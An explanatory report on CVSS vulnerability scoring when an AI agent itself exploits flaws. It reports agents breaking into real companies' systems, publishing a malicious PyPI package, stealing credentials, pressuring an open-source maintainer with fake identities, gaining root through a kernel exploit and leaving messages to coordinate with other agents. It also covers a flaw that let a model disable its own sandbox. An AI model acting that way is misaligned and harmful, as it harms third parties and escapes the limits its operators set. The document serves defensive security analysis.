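# Scoring software vulnerabilities when the attacker is the AI model itself

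## How software flaws are recorded and scored

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public method for rating the severity of a flaw in software, hardware or firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. It is owned and maintained by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Part of every score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, including how far away they can be, what kind of account they need, and whether another user has to help. These measures suit an attacker who starts outside the system. An AI agent is an AI model run with tools, such as a command line or browser, that let it take actions over many steps. Its operator has already given it a shell, credentials and network routes to do its job. When the model itself chooses to exploit a flaw, the analyst scoring it has to describe how the attacker got in, even though the operator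 provided that access in advance.

### Vulnerabilities and their identifiers

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a long-standing clearing house for reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition, under which the cause can be a programming mistake, a configuration choice, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a vulnerability somewhat more narrowly, as a weakness or flaw in how an information system functions that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

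A single flaw can affect thousands of machines and usually resembles flaws in other products, so security teams need names for both individual flaws and types of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifies particular flaws in particular products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* explain that an identifier and a public record let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability. The program authorises organisations, often vendors, to assign identifiers and publish the records. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as "buffer overflow", and any number of CVE records may be examples of the same type.

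The organisations that assign CVE identifiers have a lot of discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue is a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, whatever other vendors think. Many real problems never get an identifier; misconfigured file permissions are a common example. The US National Vulnerability Database leaves these problems out because it accepts only entries with a CVE identifier, and US federal agencies usually take an instruction to patch "known" vulnerabilities to mean the ones in that database.

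CVE identifies flaws and CWE classifies them, but neither ranks them. CVSS ranks them by severity. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps, lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. The security vendor Hive Pro (2023) describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a model of which CVEs attackers are most likely to exploit in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which an analyst reaches a level of urgency by answering questions such as whether an attacker could automate the exploitation. A flaw can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, a severe flaw in an obscure product may never attract an attacker.

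### The metrics of CVSS 3.1

CVSS 3.1 was released in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* notes that many vendors and registries have been slow to adopt 4.0 and still publish 3.1 scores. Version 3.1 is therefore more useful to learn first.

A CVSS base score depends on properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and from one user to the next. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics and some assumptions that apply to all of them. The analyst assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well, including its default defences. If the attack works only under a specific configuration, the analyst scores the product as if it had that configuration. The impact score should reflect a reasonable worst case.

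Four metrics describe exploitability.

*Attack vector* is the route by which an attacker can reach the vulnerable component. Network means the attack can come from one or more network hops away, even if the attacker has to be inside a corporate intranet. Adjacent limits the attack to a shared local network or a short-range link such as Bluetooth. Local means the attacker reads, writes or executes on the machine itself, at the keyboard or through a remote login, or relies on another person to open a malicious file. Physical means the attacker must touch the device. FIRST rates remote attacks higher because more people can attack over a network than can physically reach a machine.

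*Attack complexity* covers conditions beyond the attacker's control. It is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success takes measurable preparation, such as collecting a secret specific to the target, winning a race condition (where the result depends on which of two processes acts first) or getting into the network path between two parties.

*Privileges required* is the level of access an attacker must have before exploiting the flaw. None means no prior authorisation, Low means the rights of a basic user, and High means something like administrative control.

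*User interaction* records whether a human other than the attacker has to take part, for instance by installing a program. Its values are None and Required.

*Scope* depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, a mechanism that controls which users or processes may reach which resources. An operating system or an application can be one, and the specification also lists "a sandbox environment". Scope is Changed when a flaw in something under one authority lets the attacker affect something under a different authority, and Unchanged otherwise.

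The last three metrics measure impact. *Confidentiality* concerns who can see information, *integrity* concerns whether the information can still be trusted, and *availability* concerns whether the service keeps running. Each is rated High, Low or None. A partial loss can still be rated High. For example, an attacker who obtains only one file causes a High loss of confidentiality if that file holds the administrator's password.

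When scoring impact, analysts count only what the attacker gains from the exploit. In FIRST's example, an attacker who can already read some data exploits a flaw and can then write to it too. The analyst scores the integrity loss and sets confidentiality to None. By the same rule, any access an operator gave an agent beforehand doesn't count toward the impact.

### The base-score formula

Each metric value has a fixed number attached to it.

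| Metric | Values in CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.50 if scope is Changed) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

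The calculation begins with an impact sub-score, ISS, which combines the three impact values:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact then depends on scope:

- Scope Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Exploitability is a plain product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise:

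- Scope Unchanged: Base score = Impact + Exploitability
- Scope Changed: Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

In both cases the score is capped at 10 and always rounded up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are rated Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) notes that the specification gives no reason for the equation's form or its constants, including the fifteenth power in one term. According to the paper, members of the CVSS working group described a set of real vulnerabilities using the metrics in 2014 and 2015 and gave each a severity level. Hired mathematicians then fitted an equation to those labels. The fit was imperfect, and scores can deviate from the intended severity band by up to half a point, according to the specification.

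To check the scoring equation, Mell and colleagues took the 66 combinations of metric values that account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. Twelve experts from the working group compared these combinations in pairs. The published scores differed from the nearest scoring system consistent with the experts' judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, as intended. The test did not include an independent measure of harm, so a base score is best read as a compressed expert ranking. Very different flaws can receive the same score, because the 2,592 possible combinations map to only 101 possible scores.

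### One record, field by field

JFrog (2026) published CVE-2026-66018, a record of a flaw in its Artifactory server, on 27 July 2026, four days after reserving the number. Companies use Artifactory to store software packages and information about how they built them. OpenAI's models exploited flaws in Artifactory that same month.

The record names JFrog as the organisation that assigned the identifier, so the vendor is describing and scoring its own flaw. It lists the affected versions as 7.146.0 up to but excluding 7.146.34, and 7.161.0 up to but excluding 7.161.15. JFrog classified the weakness as CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised actor. According to the description, a caller with read access to an ordinary repository can obtain the environment properties of a protected build, along with secrets. JFrog adds that nobody has demonstrated an effect on integrity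 or availability. The record credits Khai Tran of OpenAI with finding the flaw.

The score, 6.5, comes next, with a string of abbreviations called a vector. The first half, AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N, gives the four exploitability metrics, and the second half, S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, gives scope and the three impact metrics.

Most of the vector follows easily from the description. Artifactory is a network service, so the attack vector is Network. JFrog listed no special conditions for a successful attack, so the attack complexity is Low. The caller needs only a basic user's privilege, read access to some repository, so the privileges required are Low. Nobody else has to do anything, so user interaction is None. Confidentiality is High because build secrets are restricted information, and disclosing even a small amount does serious damage.

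The arithmetic is short:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
- Sum = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5

Ordinary rounding would have given 6.4. Changing one judgement can move the score more than rounding does. If the flaw had required no privileges, the score would have been 7.5, which is rated High. With a Local attack vector, it would have been 5.5. If JFrog had judged that the scope changed, it would have been 7.7.

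FIRST tells analysts to score only the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, although the resulting values for scope and integrity may look generous to the vendor, since people steal secrets to use them elsewhere. The FIRST user guide for version 4.0 describes two cases very like this one. In the first, a remote attacker gets a web server to disclose the administrator's password. The analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether this attacker can reach a place to log in. In the second, the attacker already has an account on the machine and can log out and back in as administrator, so the analyst counts losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent with a shell is more like the second attacker, at least where the stolen secret opens something it can reach.

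CISA added the last part of the record about 41 minutes after JFrog published it. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls an organisation in this role an Authorized Data Publisher, which may enrich a record that someone else has published. CISA entered SSVC values of "none" for exploitation, "no" for automatable and "partial" for technical impact, which do not change the score of 6.5.

Two further groups of metrics can alter the base score. The temporal metrics of version 3.1 cover the maturity of exploit code, the availability of a fix, and confidence in the report. They multiply the base score by factors no greater than 1, so they can only lower it, by about a fifth at most. The organisation that runs the product sets the environmental metrics. It can raise or lower the weight of confidentiality, integrity and availability to reflect the system's importance to it, and can replace any base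 metric value with one that fits its own deployment. The new value may be more severe than the original. FIRST gives the example of a function that only highly privileged users can reach by default, but that needs no privileges in one organisation's set-up. Vendors seldom know these details, so a published record normally includes only the base score.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 of its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), on 1 November 2023. It keeps the scale and the severity bands but reorganizes many of the metrics used to calculate the score.

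Version 4.0 splits attack complexity into two metrics. Version 3.1 lowered the score by the same amount whether the attacker had to defeat a deliberate defence, such as memory randomisation, or repeat an attack until it won a race condition, although the first takes far more skill. In 4.0, *attack complexity* covers only what the attacker must do to get round security measures. A new metric, *attack requirements*, is set to None or Present and covers conditions that arise from how the system is deployed and running, such as race conditions.

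User interaction now has a middle value, Passive, for cases where the user does something ordinary and involuntary, such as viewing a page that an attacker has altered. Active means the user takes a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning.

Version 4.0 removes the Scope metric. The analyst now rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and once for any *subsequent system*, meaning another system whose security policy the exploit violates. In the user guide's first example, a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read or delete files on the host computer, so the virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the host is the subsequent system. JFrog gave no 4.0 vector for CVE-2026-66018, and anyone writing one would have to state explicitly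 how the leaked secrets affect systems other than Artifactory.

The temporal group is now called the *threat* group and has only one metric left, exploit maturity. Its value is Attacked if there are reports of attacks, even failed ones, or if tools that simplify the attack exist publicly or privately. The lower values are Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. If nobody sets a value, the calculation assumes Attacked, so threat information can still only lower a score.

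The *environmental* group works much as before. FIRST says an organisation may reduce a Network attack vector to Adjacent for systems on an isolated network with no access to or from the internet. An organisation may also mark a flaw whose exploitation could predictably injure people.

A new *supplemental* group holds six optional metrics that do not affect the score: safety, automatable, provider urgency, recovery, value density (roughly, how much an attacker gains control of in a single attack) and vulnerability response effort. Automatable means the same as in SSVC, which asks whether attackers can reliably automate every step from reconnaissance to exploitation across many targets.

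Version 4.0 also drops the multiplication. It allows about 15 million combinations of values, which the working group sorted into 270 sets of comparable severity. Experts compared the sets with one another, and the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players, turned their comparisons into a ranking. A calculator looks up the score for the set and adjusts it slightly for the exact combination. Only five members of a group of more than thirty marked where Medium ends and High begins, and the group averaged their answers.

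Under the user guide, an analyst may also give a single score to a chain, an attack that uses several flaws in sequence. The score combines the least restrictive exploitability values with the most severe impact values, and the analyst must list the separate flaws and their scores alongside it. For example, if one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with minor effects, and another gives full control of the machine to anyone with a local account, the two together let a remote attacker take full control.

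Because so many CVSS metrics are optional, a number alone doesn't show which ones were used. FIRST asks publishers to label a score CVSS-B if it uses only the base metrics, and to add T or E if it includes threat or environmental values. It also insists that a base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from FIRST's CVSS SIG, describes base scores as worst-case severity without regard to any particular system, and urges users to add the other metrics.

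### Terms for agents and sandboxes

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the software inside it can reach. *Granted access* is the credentials, network routes and ability to run code that an operator gives an agent so it can work. A *sandbox escape* happens when the agent reaches a system or network that the sandbox was supposed to block. Using granted access as intended is not an escape, even if the agent does something harmful with it. *Self-exfiltration* is a narrower term for a model copying its own weights, the numbers that define it, to a place its developer does not control. A model could escape a sandbox without copying its weights.

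*Model as attacker* means that the deployed model, not an outsider steering it, chooses to exploit a flaw. CVSS has no built-in way to represent this case, and the glossary in the FIRST user guide defines an attacker as a "human person".

Safety researchers also separate *capability*, what a model can do when someone asks or allows it to, from *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. A base score uses neither. Analysts assume a well-informed attacker and, in FIRST's words, rate a reliable exploit as Low complexity "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities", so CVE-2026-66018 scores 6.5 however capable the model in the sandbox is. The evidence behind KEV or the exploit maturity metric is closest to propensity, but it covers what attackers in general have done with a flaw, so an operator cannot use it to tell whether a newly deployed model will try to exploit that flaw.

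## Deciding whether there is a flaw to score, and who the attacker is

A CVSS score applies to a software flaw, but an agent can gain access it should not have without exploiting one. Someone may have left a network route open by mistake, or opened it on purpose and later regretted what the agent did with it. Before choosing metric values, the analyst has to determine whether the cause was a flaw, a mistake in configuration, or access granted deliberately, because normally only a software flaw gets a CVE record and a published score.

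### Flaws, misconfigurations and granted access

*The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012), a report for the US standards agency NIST, already drew this distinction when it sorted vulnerabilities into software flaws, configuration issues and feature misuse. A software flaw is an unintended error in design or code that benefits nobody. A configuration issue is a security setting that leaves the software less safe. Feature misuse means using a helpful function to cause harm, which is possible because the designer trusted people to use it properly. For example, an attacker can disguise a link in an email because the software displays formatted messages. Each category had its own scoring system, and CVSS was the one for software flaws.

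Abuse of granted access is closest to feature misuse. A shell is useful because it runs whatever the agent types, and an operator who provides one assumes the agent will type sensible things. LeMay and colleagues argued that misuse is always possible because every feature depends on such an assumption.

Under the CVE Program's current rules for assigning CVE identifiers, in force since 25 August 2026, assigning organisations should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, especially if it behaves in ways users would not expect or an attacker can exploit it directly. They should not treat a well-understood change that an authorised user made to the defaults as a vulnerability. Every record must name at least one affected product, and flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get an identifier, which rules out most private test networks. Assigners may not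 base a decision solely on the technology being AI, and if the decision is unclear, they should lean towards assigning an identifier.

One rule allows assigners to recognise new vulnerabilities when conditions around a product change, as when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure. An assigner could argue that more capable agents are a similar change, although the rule does not give that example.

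In a July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents used only the access they had been granted. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

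AISI says this was not a sandbox escape, because the internet route was open by design and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Something had clearly gone wrong, but there would be no faulty product to name in a CVE record.

### Three possible attackers

If there is a flaw, the analyst has to decide who is exploiting it. An outsider can steer a model through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a file. A user can ask the model to help with an attack. Or the model can exploit a flaw without anyone asking it to.

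Prompt injection doesn't always lead to a CVE record. Google patched a technique that had got past earlier defences to plant instructions in its Gemini assistant. According to The Hacker News, the security firm SafeBreach lists no CVE for the technique.

In a misuse case, the model may not appear in the score. California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* reports that Google believes criminals probably used an AI model to find a flaw in a popular web-based administration tool and turn it into an attack. The exploit would have bypassed two-factor authentication, but the criminals would still have needed a valid username and password. An analyst would score the flaw in the administration tool and take the need for credentials into account. The AI would not change the score because it only made the attackers more capable.

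A user might also get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, or get a request past the filters around it. The CVE Program says bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A filter that catches most but not all harmful requests seems to fit that description, though the rule doesn't mention AI filters.

When the model is the attacker, the vulnerable system is the component meant to limit it, usually the sandbox or the software that checks its commands.

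### A record that treats the model as untrusted

CVE-2026-42074 is a flaw in OpenClaude, an open-source program that lets a model write and run code from the command line. GitHub assigned the identifier and published the record, CVE Program's *OpenClaude* (2026), on 2 June. Before version 0.5.1, the default configuration let the model itself set an option that turned off the sandbox for a command, so the command could run directly on the host computer.

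The description calls the model "an untrusted principal per the project's own threat model". A principal is a party whose actions a system has to authorise, and a threat model sets out whom the system must defend against. OpenClaude's developers had therefore already decided not to rely on the model's good behaviour. The next sentence of the description says that "a prompt-injected model" can escape the sandbox, which implies an outsider who planted instructions. But the flaw doesn't depend on that outsider, since a model could have used the option without any planted instructions.

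The CVSS 4.0 score is 9.3 (Critical). CVE Program data list the attack vector as Network, with low complexity, no attack requirements, no privileges and no user interaction. The three impact metrics are all High for the vulnerable system and all None for subsequent systems. CISA added that a proof-of-concept exploit existed, that attackers could automate the attack, and that its technical impact was total. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 9.8 under CVSS 3.x.

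These values make sense for an outsider attacking from the internet, who has no account on the computer and sees OpenClaude and its host as a single target. Taking over the host therefore counts as damage to the vulnerable system. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42074* gives a 3.x vector with scope Unchanged, which reflects the same judgement.

If the model is the attacker, the boundary that matters is between the sandbox and the host. The model was already running inside OpenClaude, and the sandbox was there to protect the host. An analyst could reasonably set scope to Changed, which would raise the 3.1 score from 9.8 to 10 if the other values stayed the same. They might not, because this attacker already has a way to run commands.

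Now suppose the attacker is a user at their own computer. They can already run any command on it, so turning off OpenClaude's sandbox gains them nothing. The CVE Program says that behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and it gives an increase in an attacker's access as an example of a security impact. With this user as the attacker, there would be no flaw to score, even though the code is the same. The default setting also matters, because if OpenClaude had blocked unsandboxed commands by default and the user had knowingly allowed them, the rule on authorised changes would weigh against a CVE record.

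### Anthropic's disclosure and the Irregular tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI reported that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to leave a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, all in test environments from Irregular, an Israeli security firm that evaluates the offensive abilities of AI models.

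Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise. The model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the prompt set no limits on where the model could search. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's public releases, although they had received their usual safety training.

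The incident Anthropic considers most serious spanned four of the six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

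In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware. The model took credentials from that scanner and used them to go further into the company's infrastructure.

In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It later identified the system as real and stopped the attack.

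The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints that required no login. Anthropic found no attempt at self-exfiltration and no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. The runs still count as sandbox escapes by outcome, because the models were not supposed to be able to reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, since the Claude models got online through the environment's configuration and needed no unknown flaw.

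Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified Irregular on 27 July. It also contacted the affected organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that the original search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, saying it had been too strong to claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation.

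Other companies had similar problems in tests run by Irregular. A Meta spokesperson said that an Irregular misconfiguration had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). Google said the model stopped each time after determining that it was inside a real company's systems.

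### What a vulnerability score could record

An analyst would struggle to decide what to score in the Anthropic incidents. The open internet connection was a mistake in a private test environment, so there was no public product to list in a CVE record. The mistake was closer to a configuration issue than to a software flaw, in the terms LeMay and colleagues used.

The organisations that the models attacked also had weaknesses. A weak password is usually chosen by whoever runs the system, so it is a poor fit for a CVE record. But the application that the research model broke into had an ordinary software flaw, an SQL injection, which let an attacker's input act as a command to its database. The owner could give that flaw a base score, with or without a CVE identifier, and the score would be the same for any attacker coming from the internet.

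The malicious PyPI package would not qualify either, because the CVE Program forbids assigners from treating general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability. The scanner that leaked its credentials may well have had a flaw, but a score for that flaw would cover only the security company's system, not how the package got there.

None of these scores would show that the models had been told they were offline, or that one model stopped when it recognised a real target while another kept going. An operator deciding whether to deploy one of them would want to know both. Incident databases suit this information better because they record events. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), for instance, lists the Irregular cases as an AI incident on the grounds that an unauthorised intrusion had already caused harm.

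### Comparing the model with a human insider

Companies already worry about employees who misuse legitimate access. An agent with such access is in a similar position, and it may also know the internal systems. Many of the same controls apply, such as limiting access, requiring approval for risky actions and keeping logs.

Some security specialists would manage agents in much this way. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, as saying that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI holds and which of its actions need approval. Gan doesn't use the word "insider", but these are standard controls for insiders. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. OpenClaude's threat model is stricter still, since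 it assumes less trust in the model than most employers have in their staff.

The comparison is weaker on intent. It makes sense to ask whether an employee knew that an action was wrong, even though the employee may lie. It is harder to say what Mythos 5 knew when it published the package. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

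Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with publishing about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The model therefore didn't act like a malicious employee, but its behavior wasn't quite an honest mistake either. CVSS scoring doesn't require settling this question, because it doesn't depend on the motive of an attacker, human or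 not.

Accountability also works differently for a model. Employers can dismiss employees and courts can punish them, but nothing equivalent done to a model would obviously deter the next one, so responsibility falls on the organisations around it. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. Meta's spokesperson pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration, while Irregular told Axios in July that its investigation was still under way.

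An operator can also run many copies of a model at once. Because the copies share the same training, an attack by one is stronger evidence about the others than one employee's data theft is about a coworker. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company. But copies don't always behave identically. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run, the model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky.

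Copies can also help one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic saw no coordination in its four incidents.

One reasonable objection to treating models as insider risks is that it can put the blame in the wrong place. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". People had given the model a false account of its environment, and the model believed it. An insider who abuses trust normally knows where the boundary is. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* similarly asks whether companies can trust the outside infrastructure they use to test and contain models. Anthropic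 believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

The objection is right about the open connection, but it explains less of what the models did afterwards. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Misconfigured internet access can't explain the AISI case, because AISI enabled the internet deliberately. AISI found that some prompts wrongly led agents to think the challenge had no solution within its intended scope, which may have pushed them towards more extreme methods. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way despite having the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

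## Attack vector and privileges when the model has been given access

An analyst scoring a flaw with the model as the attacker first sets the values for attack vector and privileges required. Both lower the flaw's score when the attacker must first gain access to the machine or to an account. An agent's operator has usually given it both kinds of access before it starts work.

### What the two metrics measure

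The attack vector value depends on how an attacker's input reaches the vulnerable software. In version 3.1, FIRST reserves Network and Adjacent for software "bound to the network stack", which roughly means that traffic from other machines can reach the flaw. Local is for software that isn't bound to it.

Local is the correct Attack Vector value for a flaw that the agent reaches through its shell. The model may run in a different data centre from the shell, but its commands execute on the machine with the shell. Similarly, someone who logs in remotely from another continent still counts as a local attacker.

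The Privileges Required metric records only the access an attacker must have before the exploit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) adds that the metric doesn't depend on how the attacker got the credentials.

The reductions are fairly large. In the 3.1 formula, Local lowers the exploitability part of the score by 35% compared with Network, and Low privileges lower it by 27% compared with None. Take a flaw that is easy to exploit, needs no help from a user, and causes High losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability within one scope. It scores 9.8 if anyone on the network can exploit it, 8.8 if the attacker needs a basic account, and 7.8 if the attacker must also be local.

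FIRST bases the attack vector discount on the number of potential attackers. It gives no reason for the privileges discount, but similar reasoning presumably applies, since most people have no account on any given system. Needing local access or an account is an obstacle for an outsider. A criminal who wants to use a local flaw against a bank must first get code running on one of the bank's machines, perhaps by tricking an employee or exploiting another flaw, and the bank has a chance to notice.

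### Why the discount is misleading for an agent

An agent with a shell already has the system access and account privileges that an outside attacker would have to obtain. The operator started the container and issued the account, so there is no break-in to detect.

The assumption that local attackers are rare also fails. Perhaps a handful of people can log in to an ordinary company server, while many more can send it traffic. A cluster that runs agents can have more potential attackers inside it than outside. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026, has 898 tasks, and each run took place in its own container. One pass through the evaluation therefore puts 898 agents on OpenAI's machines with the means to run code there, while few outsiders could have reached those containers. With that many local agents, rarity doesn't justify a lower score.

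A reasonable defence of the discount is that a CVSS score measures what the flaw adds. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* likewise limits impact to what the attacker gains. An agent that uses a flaw to go from basic user to administrator gains a lot, but it already had the shell. If the operator had run the agent as an administrator of the whole machine, a flaw that grants administrator rights would have given it nothing, and there would be no impact to score.

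This defence seems right about the software, but it is less useful to an operator deciding what to patch first, because the operator's risk depends partly on the access it has already granted.

### A kernel flaw scored 7.8

CVE-2026-53362 is a flaw in the Linux kernel. Its record, published on 4 July, lists versions from 6.0 up to a series of fixed releases as affected (CVE, 2026). The kernel's developers assigned the identifier and scored the flaw at 7.8. Their vector is AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N for exploitability and S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H for scope and impact.

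Unusually, they also gave a reason for each value. The attack vector is Local because only a program already running on the machine can reach the faulty code. Although that code handles IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, packets arriving from elsewhere never pass through it. Any ordinary user can trigger the flaw, so the privileges required are Low. The attacker needs neither lucky timing nor help from a victim. The three impact values are High because the flaw lets an attacker corrupt the kernel's memory.

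On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found that the worker machine they were running on had a vulnerable kernel. They adapted a public exploit for CVE-2026-53362, gained root access (full administrative control) to the machine, and moved from there into connected systems. The 7.8 score was already public, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, listed it with the same vector in a version dated that day. An operator who sorted its patches by base score would have ranked this one below the patches for every Critical flaw, partly because the score was lowered for requiring access that agents on its machines already had.

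The effect of the two metrics is easy to isolate, because everything else in the vector stays the same. The impact part of the score is 5.873. With the published values, exploitability is 1.835, and the total of 7.708 rounds up to 7.8. Changing the two metrics gives:

| Attack vector | Privileges required | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Low | 7.8 | High |
| Adjacent | Low | 8.0 | High |
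| Local | None | 8.4 | High |
| Network | Low | 8.8 | High |
| Network | None | 9.8 | Critical |

Removing the need for an account adds 0.6 points to the Local version and a full point to the Network version, because the formula multiplies the attack vector and privileges values together. The flaw reaches the Critical band only if both values change. An operator couldn't make it Critical by declaring the worker machine especially important, because under FIRST's rules, raising the importance of confidentiality, integrity or availability makes no difference once the impact values are all High.

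### Whether CVSS allows the higher scores

Neither change belongs in the published base score, which covers properties of the flaw that are the same for every user. FIRST lets an analyst publish several base scores for one flaw when it behaves differently across product versions, platforms or operating systems, but it doesn't list different kinds of attacker as a reason to do so.

That leaves the environmental metrics. An organisation can use two of these, modified attack vector (MAV) and modified privileges required (MPR), to replace the corresponding base values for its own deployment.

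The case for raising the score this way starts from FIRST's example of a function that normally needs high privileges but needs none in one organisation. In version 4.0, FIRST writes that "administrative privileges might be granted by default without authenticating the user", which comes close to describing an agent's sandbox. An operator whose agents all start with a working account and never have to log in has done something similar with ordinary privileges.

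FIRST also disregards some accounts that don't keep attackers out. If attackers can sign up and grant themselves the privileges they need as part of the attack, the account generally doesn't count as a requirement. Unchanged default passwords should be scored like passwords built into the software, for which Privileges Required is usually None.

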